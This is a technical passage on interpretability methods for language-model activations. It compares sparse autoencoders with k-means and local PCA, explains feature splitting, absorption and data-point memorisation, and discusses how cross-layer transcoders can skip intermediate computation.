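Even Gaussian data would be easy to cluster with so much variance in one direction. Suppose one direction has 81.9% of the variance and the other 511 share the rest equally. Choosing among 16,384 centroids takes 14 bits. The best code uses the first five or six bits on the dominant direction, until the error there is as small as the variance in each of the others. The remaining bits make little difference, so the limit on explained variance is 82%, compared with 3.7% when all directions have equal variance.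 In Delisle and Tan's data, the next 64 components hold about two thirds of the remaining variance, which raises the limit to about 84%. These limits are within the range of the Pythia-70M scores, and the unchecked result of 70–85% would also be plausible if the random data had a similar covariance.

The best control is therefore Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Equal-variance noise has neither concentrated variance nor clusters, so either could explain why k-means scores higher on the activations than on the noise. The Gaussian control has the same concentrated variance as the activations but no further structure. If k-means scores higher on the activations than on this control, the difference must come from clusters or some other departure from a Gaussian distribution. A higher score would still not be evidence of composition, because the lookup table for coloured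 shapes would also pass this test.

The control should use the same layer and tokens as the main experiment, because the covariance depends heavily on both. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. In the GPT-2 replication, k-means scored 87%, when massive activations should have brought it to about 97%, so the replication probably left out most of them or used a layer where they matter less. Massive activations may therefore explain much of the Pythia-70M result but not the GPT-2 result.

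Another option is to score only the variance outside the dominant direction. If k-means had fully captured that direction in Delisle and Tan's Pythia-70M data, a total score of 87% would mean it explained only 28% of the remaining variance. SAEs also score lower on this measure. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

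SAEs do retain an advantage over PCA on this stricter measure. Delisle and Tan gave each method 64 coefficients and measured the share of the variance outside the dominant direction that remained unexplained:

| Method | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, same 64 components for every token | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| PCA, best 64 components for each token | 21.1% | 36.2% |
| TopK SAE | 11.6% | 14.1% |

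The SAE must be using something beyond the covariance, though part of its advantage may come from having four times as many directions to choose from. Delisle and Tan did not include k-means, so their comparison cannot show whether the SAE is using clusters or reusable parts.

### SAEs between k-means and local PCA

Budd and colleagues explain geometrically how an SAE differs from clustering. All activations with the same set of active latents form a region of activation space. Within each region, the SAE's output is an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant), so the SAE as a whole is piecewise affine.

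K-means is a simpler patchwork, where each region has a constant output, its centroid. The most accurate patchwork for a given set of regions goes further and runs a separate PCA in each one:

x̂ = μ + (ξ₁·(x − μ))ξ₁ + (ξ₂·(x − μ))ξ₂ + …

Here μ is the average activation in the region, and the ξ's are the directions in which activations in that region vary most. If each coefficient adds a penalty of λ, the best choice is to keep exactly the directions whose variance within the region exceeds λ. A region where activations vary in more directions therefore gets more coefficients.

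SAEs fall between these extremes. Their outputs can vary within a region, which k-means outputs cannot, but they have to build every region's output from the same dictionary. Budd and colleagues illustrated this with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The SAEs had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one PCA direction per cluster.

Sharing the dictionary gives an SAE far more regions than k-means. K-means with 16,384 centroids has 16,384 regions, while a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 32 has about 10⁹⁹ possible active sets. Sharing also makes coefficients comparable across regions, because an SAE latent adds the same direction wherever it is active, whereas the first coefficient in local PCA refers to a different direction in each region. The geometry allows regions to share directions but doesn't guarantee that they do so in a meaningful way. If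 each latent fired in only one region, the SAE would be little more than k-means with adjustable strengths.

Some researchers deliberately use small SAEs for clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes training SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on activations for whole sentences to produce a list of reasoning mechanisms, and calls this "a subspace clustering method". The paper uses a small dictionary because the number of latents limits how many mechanisms the list can contain.

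### Clustering in larger models

A commenter on the Pythia-70M experiment doubted that clustering would work as well in larger models. The commenter argued that small models have mostly token-like features, so one cluster per activation may be enough. But an activation in a larger model may belong to many clusters at once, and representing it would then require a dictionary whose entries can be combined.

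Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, provide a partial test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their main method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), is close to the local PCA described above: it assigns an activation to a region and then describes its offset from the region's centre with ten coordinates. They also ran plain k-means as a baseline. Their mean squared errors on Wikipedia text were:

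| Model and layer | Public SAE | K-means, 1K | K-means, 8K | K-means, 32K | MFA, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

In three of the four rows, k-means with 32,000 centroids had 1.3 to 1.9 times the error of the SAE. Adding centroids reduced the error slowly. At layer 6 of Gemma, each doubling reduced it by 6–7%, and at that rate k-means would need around 20 million centroids to match the SAE. Slow improvement is expected if activations combine many attributes, but high-dimensional Gaussian noise would also produce it.

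In the row for layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error is more than three times that of k-means with just 1,000 centroids, although Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had lower error in all settings. A fault in the SAE or its evaluation seems more likely than such a large advantage for clustering at one layer. The errors are also not divided by the total variance, so they cannot be compared directly with the 72–87% for Pythia-70M.

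The results give less support to the idea that clusters work only when features are token-like. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to help label a sample of MFA regions as narrow (concentrated on a specific word or pattern, such as "in") or broad (covering a theme, such as films or emotions). Adding regions made them mostly narrow in Gemma, but in Llama, the larger model, most remained broad even with 32,000 regions. The models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that clusters can follow themes as well as tokens.

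Clusters can also carry information that a model uses. Shafran and colleagues tested this by editing parts of the decomposition and checking whether the model's answers changed as intended. For facts about a city's continent, country or language, the centroids alone did about as well as the full method in Gemma. But a single factor analyser, with no clusters, also matched the full method on these tasks, so the division into regions wasn't necessary. Neither simpler method was enough for a task about which option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question, where the full method scored 80%, the centroids alone 39%, and the single factor analyser 35%.

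## How splitting turns shared features into a lookup table

K-means assigns each activation a single entry by design. Training can lead an SAE to a similar arrangement, because using one latent for a combination of features lowers the sparsity penalty. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. Some splits reflect distinctions that the network uses, while others only reduce the number of active latents.

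### Why a latent for "A and B" pays

Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent, with probabilities pA and pB. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of pA + pB. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it with an SAE that has three latents: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both, whose direction is the sum of the other two. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation equally well. But an input with both features now activates one latent instead of two, so if pAB is the probability of that happening,

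L0 = pA + pB − pAB

An ordinary encoder can produce these latents. If the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and a and b are the activation's components along them, the latents are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1).

The combined latent lowers L0 even if A and B are unrelated. If they are independent and each occurs on 10% of inputs, they coincide on 1%, and L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19. Correlated features coincide more often, so the saving is larger. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a split can therefore score better on the training objective even when the underlying features have no general and specific levels.

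The L1 penalty also falls. If all directions have length one, an input with both features has a penalty of 2 when the features have separate latents and √2, about 1.41, when they share one.

### From pairs to every combination

Repeating the same step turns the factored dictionary for coloured shapes into the lookup table. The dictionary starts with 30 latents and an L0 of 3. A new latent for "red circle" fires on 10 of the 1,000 inputs. If the "red" and "circle" latents don't fire on those inputs, L0 falls to 2.99. Once all 100 pairs of colour and shape have latents, the latents for single colours and shapes never fire and can be removed. Combining the pairs with sizes then completes the table.

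| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| One per colour and shape pair, one per size | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
| One per full combination | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row and at every intermediate step. With a TopK encoder at k = 2, splitting improves reconstruction, because the factored dictionary can represent only two of an input's three attributes.

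*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version of this example, with three colours and three shapes, to explain why a large SAE might learn nine combinations instead of six basic features.

Each reduction in L0 takes more latents than the last. Lowering L0 from 3 to 2 takes 80 more latents, and lowering it from 2 to 1 takes another 890. A narrow SAE should therefore gain more from using its latents for missing features than for combinations of features it already has. Combining features becomes worthwhile when the SAE has latents to spare.

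If the SAE has enough latents, though, no dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly has a lower L1 penalty than the lookup table. Because each latent's direction has length one, the sum of the latents' contributions can't be longer than the sum of their values. The values must therefore add up to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct, which is √3 here if the offset is zero. The lookup table reaches this minimum on every input.

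*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes the same end point for data in general. As the dictionary widens, the optimal solution divides the data more finely, until each ray (a set of activations that point in the same direction and differ only in strength) has its own latent. The analysis of this limit covers dictionaries with at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, which is about 500 billion latents for a million activations. The result therefore shows where the objective leads rather than what any real SAE has reached.

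### Absorption needs no extra latents

If B never occurs without A, an SAE can reduce L0 by the same amount without widening its dictionary. It doesn't need a latent for B alone, so it can use that latent to represent A and B together. Since pAB equals pB, L0 falls from pA + pB to pA.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this "feature absorption". In its main example, because the word "short" always starts with S, an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and keep the general "starts with S" latent silent on that word. The general latent then appears to detect words starting with S, but has exceptions that nobody would guess from its label.

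Their proof uses a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Let f₁ be the direction of the general feature and f₂ that of the specific one, perpendicular and of length one. The latents and their decoder directions are

z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·x), with direction f₁

z₂ = ReLU(f₂·x), with direction f₂ + δf₁

When only the general feature is present, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the output is f₁. When both are present, z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, so the output is

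(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The specific latent supplies exactly as much of f₁ as the general latent has given up, so reconstruction is perfect for every δ. Meanwhile, the latent values add up to 1 when only the general feature is present and to 2 − δ when both are. If these cases have probabilities p₁₀ and p₁₁, the expected penalty is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

It falls steadily as δ rises, provided the specific feature ever occurs.

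The proof does take one liberty. The direction f₂ + δf₁ has length √(1 + δ²), but SAE training usually fixes every direction at length one. With the length fixed, z₂ has to rise to √(1 + δ²), and the penalty when both features are present becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but it starts at 2 and ends at 1.41 instead of 1, so the conclusion holds with a smaller saving. L0 behaves differently, since both latents stay active until δ reaches 1. The proof compares solutions within a single family, so it shows that the clean solution isn't optimal, but it doesn't show where training will end up.

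Chanin and colleagues checked this by training SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four, because it had no spare latents for combinations. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature's direction into the rare feature's latent. The two remaining features were unaffected.

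Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, extend the argument to TopK. According to their lemma, both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over the clean solution when reconstruction is equally good. They consider a feature with strength z₁ and a perpendicular remainder with strength z₂, each along a direction of length one. If the remainder's latent takes over a fraction α of the feature, the latent values add up to

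(1 − α)z₁ + √(α²z₁² + z₂²)

This is less than z₁ + z₂ for any α above zero, because the hypotenuse of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. When both strengths are 1, it equals the corrected penalty for absorption. The paper's formula for the tilted direction has α the wrong way round, but its penalty calculation matches this one. TopK gains nothing from a partial takeover, but at α = 1 an input with both parts needs one active latent instead of two, which frees a latent to reconstruct something else.

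The lemma depends on the ratio of z₁ to z₂ being the same on every input. A latent always adds the same direction, so it cannot represent two features by itself if their relative strengths vary. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the common feature vary a little in artificial data, its latent stayed on as a weak correction. Its value was 0.22 when both features were present at full strength, compared with 1 when the common feature occurred alone. It switched off entirely when the common feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Weaker absorption also appeared when the rare feature occurred on its own 5% of the time.

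Dorrell reaches a more general result about hierarchies, with no assumption about how the data arose. If a dictionary is optimal under an L1 penalty, none of its latents fires only when another is active. A "short" latent that fires only alongside a "starts with S" latent breaks this rule, so the dictionary has to split or absorb the general feature. Split latents are therefore not evidence that the network lacks that feature.

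### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to detect each letter in the model's activations, then looked for SAE latents that detected the same letters. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but the latent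 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent did.

The model relied on this contribution. Chanin and colleagues deleted each active latent in turn and measured how far the correct letter's logit fell relative to the average logit of the wrong letters. Deleting the "short" latent lowered this margin by more than 6, while deleting any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

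They then defined an absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. A word counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its first letter, all the main latents for that letter do not activate, and a single other latent carries the information. That latent must point at least slightly along the probe's direction, and deleting it must reduce the margin by at least 1.0 more than deleting any other latent.

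Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Letter latents in sparser SAEs tended to miss many words but were usually right when they fired, while those in less sparse SAEs caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. No SAE's latents matched the probes.

The rate probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also can't be measured after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. But spelling is unusually favourable to absorption, since each word has one fixed first letter and SAEs already have many latents for single words. The experiments do not establish how often absorption affects broader concepts.

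### What wider dictionaries contain

Early examples of splitting came from Bricken and colleagues' small language model. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite dozens of latents in that work that represent the letter "P" in different contexts. But larger SAEs can also represent new features. Leask and colleagues describe a 2024 Anthropic study in which a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

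Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to separate these two effects. They take a latent from a larger SAE and insert it into a smaller one. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call these reconstruction latents, and use them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

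Testing every possible swap would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by direction. For GPT-2, a latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. When an SAE with 1,536 latents was compared to one with 768, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel, including one that fires on "make sure". Adding novel latents raised L0 and lowered the error. Swapping in the reconstruction latents lowered L0 and, on average, lowered the error further.

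The two effects roughly cancel in L0 as the dictionary grows. These are some of their SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all trained with the same sparsity penalty:

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the SAEs got wider, L0 levelled off near 43 while the error kept falling. If wider SAEs only combined existing latents, L0 should fall towards 1 and the error should stay about the same. These SAEs are therefore far from being lookup tables, but they could still contain many combination latents that don't show up in the averages.

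Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent SAE. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

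The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The result would also fit a network with a separate feature for Einstein, whose direction could lie near those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about width. They propose that activations consist of a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. Even a small dictionary benefits from including the basic terms, because one with a word for "tree by a sidewalk" but none for "tree" would be awkward to use for a tree standing alone.

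They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. They also tracked hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. In all three, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered both general and specific levels best. As the theory had predicted, some general features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones.

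One of their theorems shows that if features vary freely in strength, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly while using fewer active features per input than the atoms do. This doesn't rule out the lookup table for coloured shapes, because every colour, shape and size there has strength one, so one direction per combination is enough. If "red" and "circle" could each take any strength, a perfect table would need infinitely many entries. Real activations do vary in strength, which helps to explain why SAEs stop short of a full table. But training data are finite, so a wide enough SAE could still fit them with one feature per ray.

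The 70% figure also covers only a small part of a large dictionary. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, the matches for those persistent features make up only about 2% of the latents. The rest could be new atoms, finer divisions or combinations. Peng and colleagues also stress that their predictions depend on choosing a suitable sparsity, and a setting that is too sparse brings back the pressure to combine features. Such settings may be common, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a finding that many widely used SAEs have too low an L0.

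Gao and colleagues likewise found that wider SAEs were generally better at recovering known features. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting sentiment, they looked for the single latent that gave the best classifier. Part of the improvement may come simply from having more latents to choose from.

### Telling useful splits from cheap ones

Ayonrinde and colleagues consider splitting desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction, and undesirable when it uses extra latents without explaining more. In an explanation of the network, the distinction should also be one the network uses. They propose deciding such cases by counting bits, which a later section discusses.

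Stitching tests whether a latent adds information to a smaller SAE. In the coloured shapes example, the insertion test would correctly show that a "large red circle" latent adds nothing to the factored dictionary. Inserting it would increase the error, because "large", "red" and "circle" already reconstruct that input. The shortcut based on direction would wrongly class the latent as novel at a threshold of 0.7, because its cosine similarity with each of the three is only 1/√3, about 0.58. Counts of novel latents may therefore include some that combine three or more features. Stitching also can't show whether the network uses the information a latent adds.

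To find clean splits, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on the best k latents for a concept and check whether adding one more raises its F1 score by over 0.03. For words starting with L, adding a second latent raised the score noticeably, because one latent fired on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". For N, a second latent made little difference. They don't regard a split like L's as a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and together cover the general concept. Absorption is worse because the missing cases are scattered among latents with unrelated labels.

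Another approach is to look for duplicates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a good dictionary should have one latent per concept. If it has more latents than there are concepts, some must be dead or repeat others. They measure repetition by looking for latents with nearly identical directions. In hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest share of total activation were more redundant than the rest and harder to interpret. But this method would miss the lookup table, where even the closest entries, such as large red circles and small red circles, have a cosine similarity of only 0.67. We also don't know the right number of concepts for any real network.

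Interventions come closest to testing whether a network uses a distinction. If deleting the uppercase and lowercase latents changes the output in different ways, the network treats the two cases differently. For a combination such as "red circle", we can compare the effect of deleting the combined latent with the separate effects of deleting "red" and "circle". If the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones, we learn nothing new about the computation from the combined latent.

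Splitting makes such tests harder because a concept's effect may be spread over several latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores latents by how strongly their directions engage the model's attention weights. If an SAE represents one vector as the sum of two latents, each gets only part of the score a single latent would have had, and both may fall below the threshold. The paper suggests this as one reason fewer latents passed in Llama-3.1-8B.

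Chanin and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they tried to change which first letter Gemma-2-2B reported. They switched off the latent for the true letter and switched on one for another letter. This worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, which would happen if the wider SAEs held more of the letter information outside the main latent. A fair test has to delete the related latents together as well as one at a time.

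## Dictionaries that memorise data points

At its limit, splitting gives every activation its own latent. Storing the activations themselves produces such a dictionary without training. Every training input then has an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, whatever the network computes. Decompositions of a network's computations can fail similarly, by using a separate part for one training example where the network applies a general rule.

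### Stored copies and new data

A dictionary of stored activations perfectly reconstructs only those activations. If it can use only one entry for a new input, its best reconstruction is the nearest stored activation, which amounts to k-means with one cluster per training point.

Suppose the dictionary for coloured shapes holds every input except the large red circle. Copying one of the entries nearest to it, such as the large red square, gives a squared error of 2, while guessing the average activation gives 2.7. Explained variance is therefore 26% on the missing input, compared with 100% on the other 999.

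Unstructured data give a much worse result, as they did with k-means. If a dictionary stores a million points from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 512 dimensions, replacing a new point with the nearest stored one gives a squared error of about 1.5 times the variance, which is worse than guessing the average. Real activations are easier because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but the training score still doesn't show how accurate a stored copy will be on new text.

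The picture changes if the dictionary can combine entries. Three stored activations reconstruct the missing circle exactly:

large red circle = large red square + large blue circle − large blue square

The blue parts cancel, as do the square parts and one of the two "large" parts. The 28 inputs that determine all 1,000 activations can serve as a dictionary, and each input then needs at most four active entries, with an average of 3.7. This dictionary of stored examples is slightly smaller and slightly less sparse than the factored dictionary, which has 30 entries and an L0 of 3.

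### Building a dictionary from stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, turned this idea into a practical method. They wanted a cheaper alternative to SAEs, which need activations from hundreds of millions of tokens. ITDA has no encoder weights to train. Its dictionary consists of activations from the training text, each scaled to length one, and it grows as follows:

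1. Start with a small dictionary, such as the most common activations.
2. Take the next training activation and reconstruct it from the current dictionary, using a fixed number of entries.
3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, add the activation to the dictionary. Otherwise move on.
4. Remove duplicates, which can arise because the method processes activations in batches.

In ITDA, the designer chooses the acceptable error τ and the width follows from it, whereas an SAE's designer chooses the width and accepts the resulting error. With τ at zero and one active entry per input, ITDA would store every activation that pointed in a new direction, which is the limit Dorrell described for wide dictionaries. Allowing more error or more entries per input keeps the dictionary small, because ITDA stores a new activation only if existing entries can't approximate it well enough.

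The reconstruction step uses matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s. It finds the dictionary entry whose dot product with the activation is largest in absolute value, then subtracts that entry's contribution. It repeats both steps on the remainder until it has used the allowed number of entries.

To reconstruct the missing large red circle, matching pursuit picks the right three examples, or an equivalent three, in three steps. But it fixes each coefficient when it picks the entry, so the first three coefficients are 0.67, 0.44 and −0.41 instead of 1, 1 and −1. The result explains 79% of the variance. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that refits all the coefficients after each step, would reconstruct the circle exactly. Leask and colleagues describe the plain version, although they name the orthogonal one in their pseudocode for building the dictionary.

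On loss recovered, ITDA dictionaries cropped to a fixed size generally did better than ReLU SAEs and worse than TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models, and substantially worse than the available SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The ITDA dictionaries reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens. For GPT-2 small, building one took about eight minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. This speed made it possible to build dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, though evaluating them on SAEBench took too much compute.

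Each entry is labelled with the prompt and token that produced it. In the dictionary for the 70-billion-parameter model, an entry from the word "surprising" was most active on expressions of surprise and amazement. But a label can mislead, because it doesn't show by itself whether the token or its context matters. One entry came from the word "a" in a passage advertising homework help, and it was most active on text about helping students. Leask and colleagues chose these examples by hand.

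The sample decompositions show both reuse and noise. For the word "information" in a patent for a camera system, the strongest entry came from a passage about electronic imaging of financial documents, and another came from an account of gathering information about labour pain. These plausibly supply the subject and the word, respectively. But the decomposition also includes passages about knee joints and a login form in Portuguese, which have no obvious connection to the patent.

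ITDA's results show that storing examples does not in itself make a dictionary degenerate. ITDA uses dozens of entries to represent each activation, so one stored activation contributes to many others and the dictionary can describe new text. A lookup table with the same entries could not do this. The comparison with SAEs also depends on how each method finds its codes. Matching pursuit searches for a good code for each input, while an SAE's encoder produces one in a single step, so a better search may make up for a worse dictionary. The storage needed for the vectors counts towards description length, which a later section covers.

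### A transcoder that memorises one point

An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder describes a layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input through a set of sparse latents. Researchers then use the latents in place of the layer to trace how a model reaches its answer. This use sets a higher standard for the latents, because a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different method than the layer uses.

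Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of this. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The correct transcoder has two latents per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative. Training produced almost exactly this solution. The sparsity penalty levels off for large latent values, so it approximates a count of active latents more closely than the L1 penalty does.

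Olah then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This point, p, has a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed what Olah calls a datapoint feature:

y += p · ReLU(λp·x − b)

The latent measures how closely x matches p, subtracts a threshold b, and adds a copy of p to the output. With λ = 1 and b = 2, it works like the "large red circle" latent in the lookup table. It is 1 at p, which gives the correct output, and zero for nearly all other inputs.

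The datapoint feature lowers the loss because it represents p with one active latent, while the correct solution needs three. If p makes up 5% of the data, average L0 falls by 0.1. The original network has no corresponding mechanism, since it processes each coordinate separately, even when the first three are all 1.

To get this saving, the latents for the first three coordinates have to be inactive at p. In Olah's experiment, they had rotated to become inactive there. But a latent that computes ReLU(x₁) must also be inactive when only x₂ is present, whether x₂ is positive or negative, so it has to give x₂ no weight. The same applies to x₃, so the latent will be active at p. Making it inactive there introduces either errors or extra active latents on ordinary inputs. Memorising p is therefore worthwhile only if p is common enough and the sparsity penalty strong enough to outweigh these errors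 or extra active latents.

This fits what Olah found by varying both settings. Datapoint features needed some repetition and some sparsity penalty, and the product of the two determined how much memorisation occurred. At 5% repetition, memorisation was marginal, but a datapoint feature was already visible. To measure memorisation, Olah took each latent's contribution to the output at p, found its size in the direction of p, and subtracted its largest contribution to any one of the three coordinates. Negative results counted as zero. A latent that outputs exactly p scores √3 − 1, about 0.73, and a latent for a single coordinate scores zero.

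A datapoint feature isn't a mistake if the model has memorised the same data point. But repetition in the transcoder's own training data can produce the same kind of feature when the model has memorised nothing. Olah presents the work as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. The work shows that unfaithful memorisation can happen, but not how common it is in transcoders for language models.

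### Matching the Jacobian

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the two systems respond to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate.

At p, the absolute-value network's Jacobian is the identity matrix on the first three coordinates, because each output depends only on its own input. If the datapoint feature with λ = 1 is the only active latent, the transcoder's Jacobian is a three-by-three block of ones, so raising x₁ slightly would raise all three outputs when it should raise only the first. The network and the transcoder give the same output at p, but the six off-diagonal ones show that they compute it differently.

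Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

Full Jacobians of a large model would take a lot of compute to calculate. Multiplying the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original by random vectors and comparing the results is enough, because the average squared difference is proportional to the penalty. With the penalty in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared. The latents for the three affected coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder still didn't match the original perfectly.

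A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can change the Jacobian a great deal while hardly activating, so it adds little to an L1 penalty. Olah observed this behaviour and found that the penalty that levels off reduced it considerably.

Superposition also complicates matching the Jacobian. If a network spreads one feature across ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating that feature leaves small traces of the others in the Jacobian. A transcoder that copied the Jacobian exactly would have to reproduce these traces, so Olah recommends matching it more closely without aiming for a perfect match.

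### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a latent that reads from one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. This design is meant for features that several layers build together, which would otherwise appear as a near-duplicate latent in each layer. But it also lets a latent in an early layer produce a later layer's result while skipping the steps in between.

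A group of researchers demonstrated this with a hand-built network in a one-week project that they wrote up on a forum. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines these results:

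i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

So i is 1 only if both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder was trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents available per layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four handled cases where an XOR was false. The researchers describe the result as a lookup table. Ordinary per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly but kept the second step.

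The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it increases with the number of active latents but depends little or not at all on how many layers they write to. Under TopK, writing to another layer adds no penalty. Other designs also penalise the length of a latent's output vectors, but they concatenate the vectors for all layers before measuring it. If a latent writes vectors of equal length to N layers, the penalty grows with √N. Writing to two layers therefore incurs 1.41 times the penalty of writing to one, while using a separate latent in each layer incurs twice the penalty. The same reduction in penalty encourages feature absorption.

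Signs of the same tendency also appeared in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained with a matching setup had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers, whereas the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

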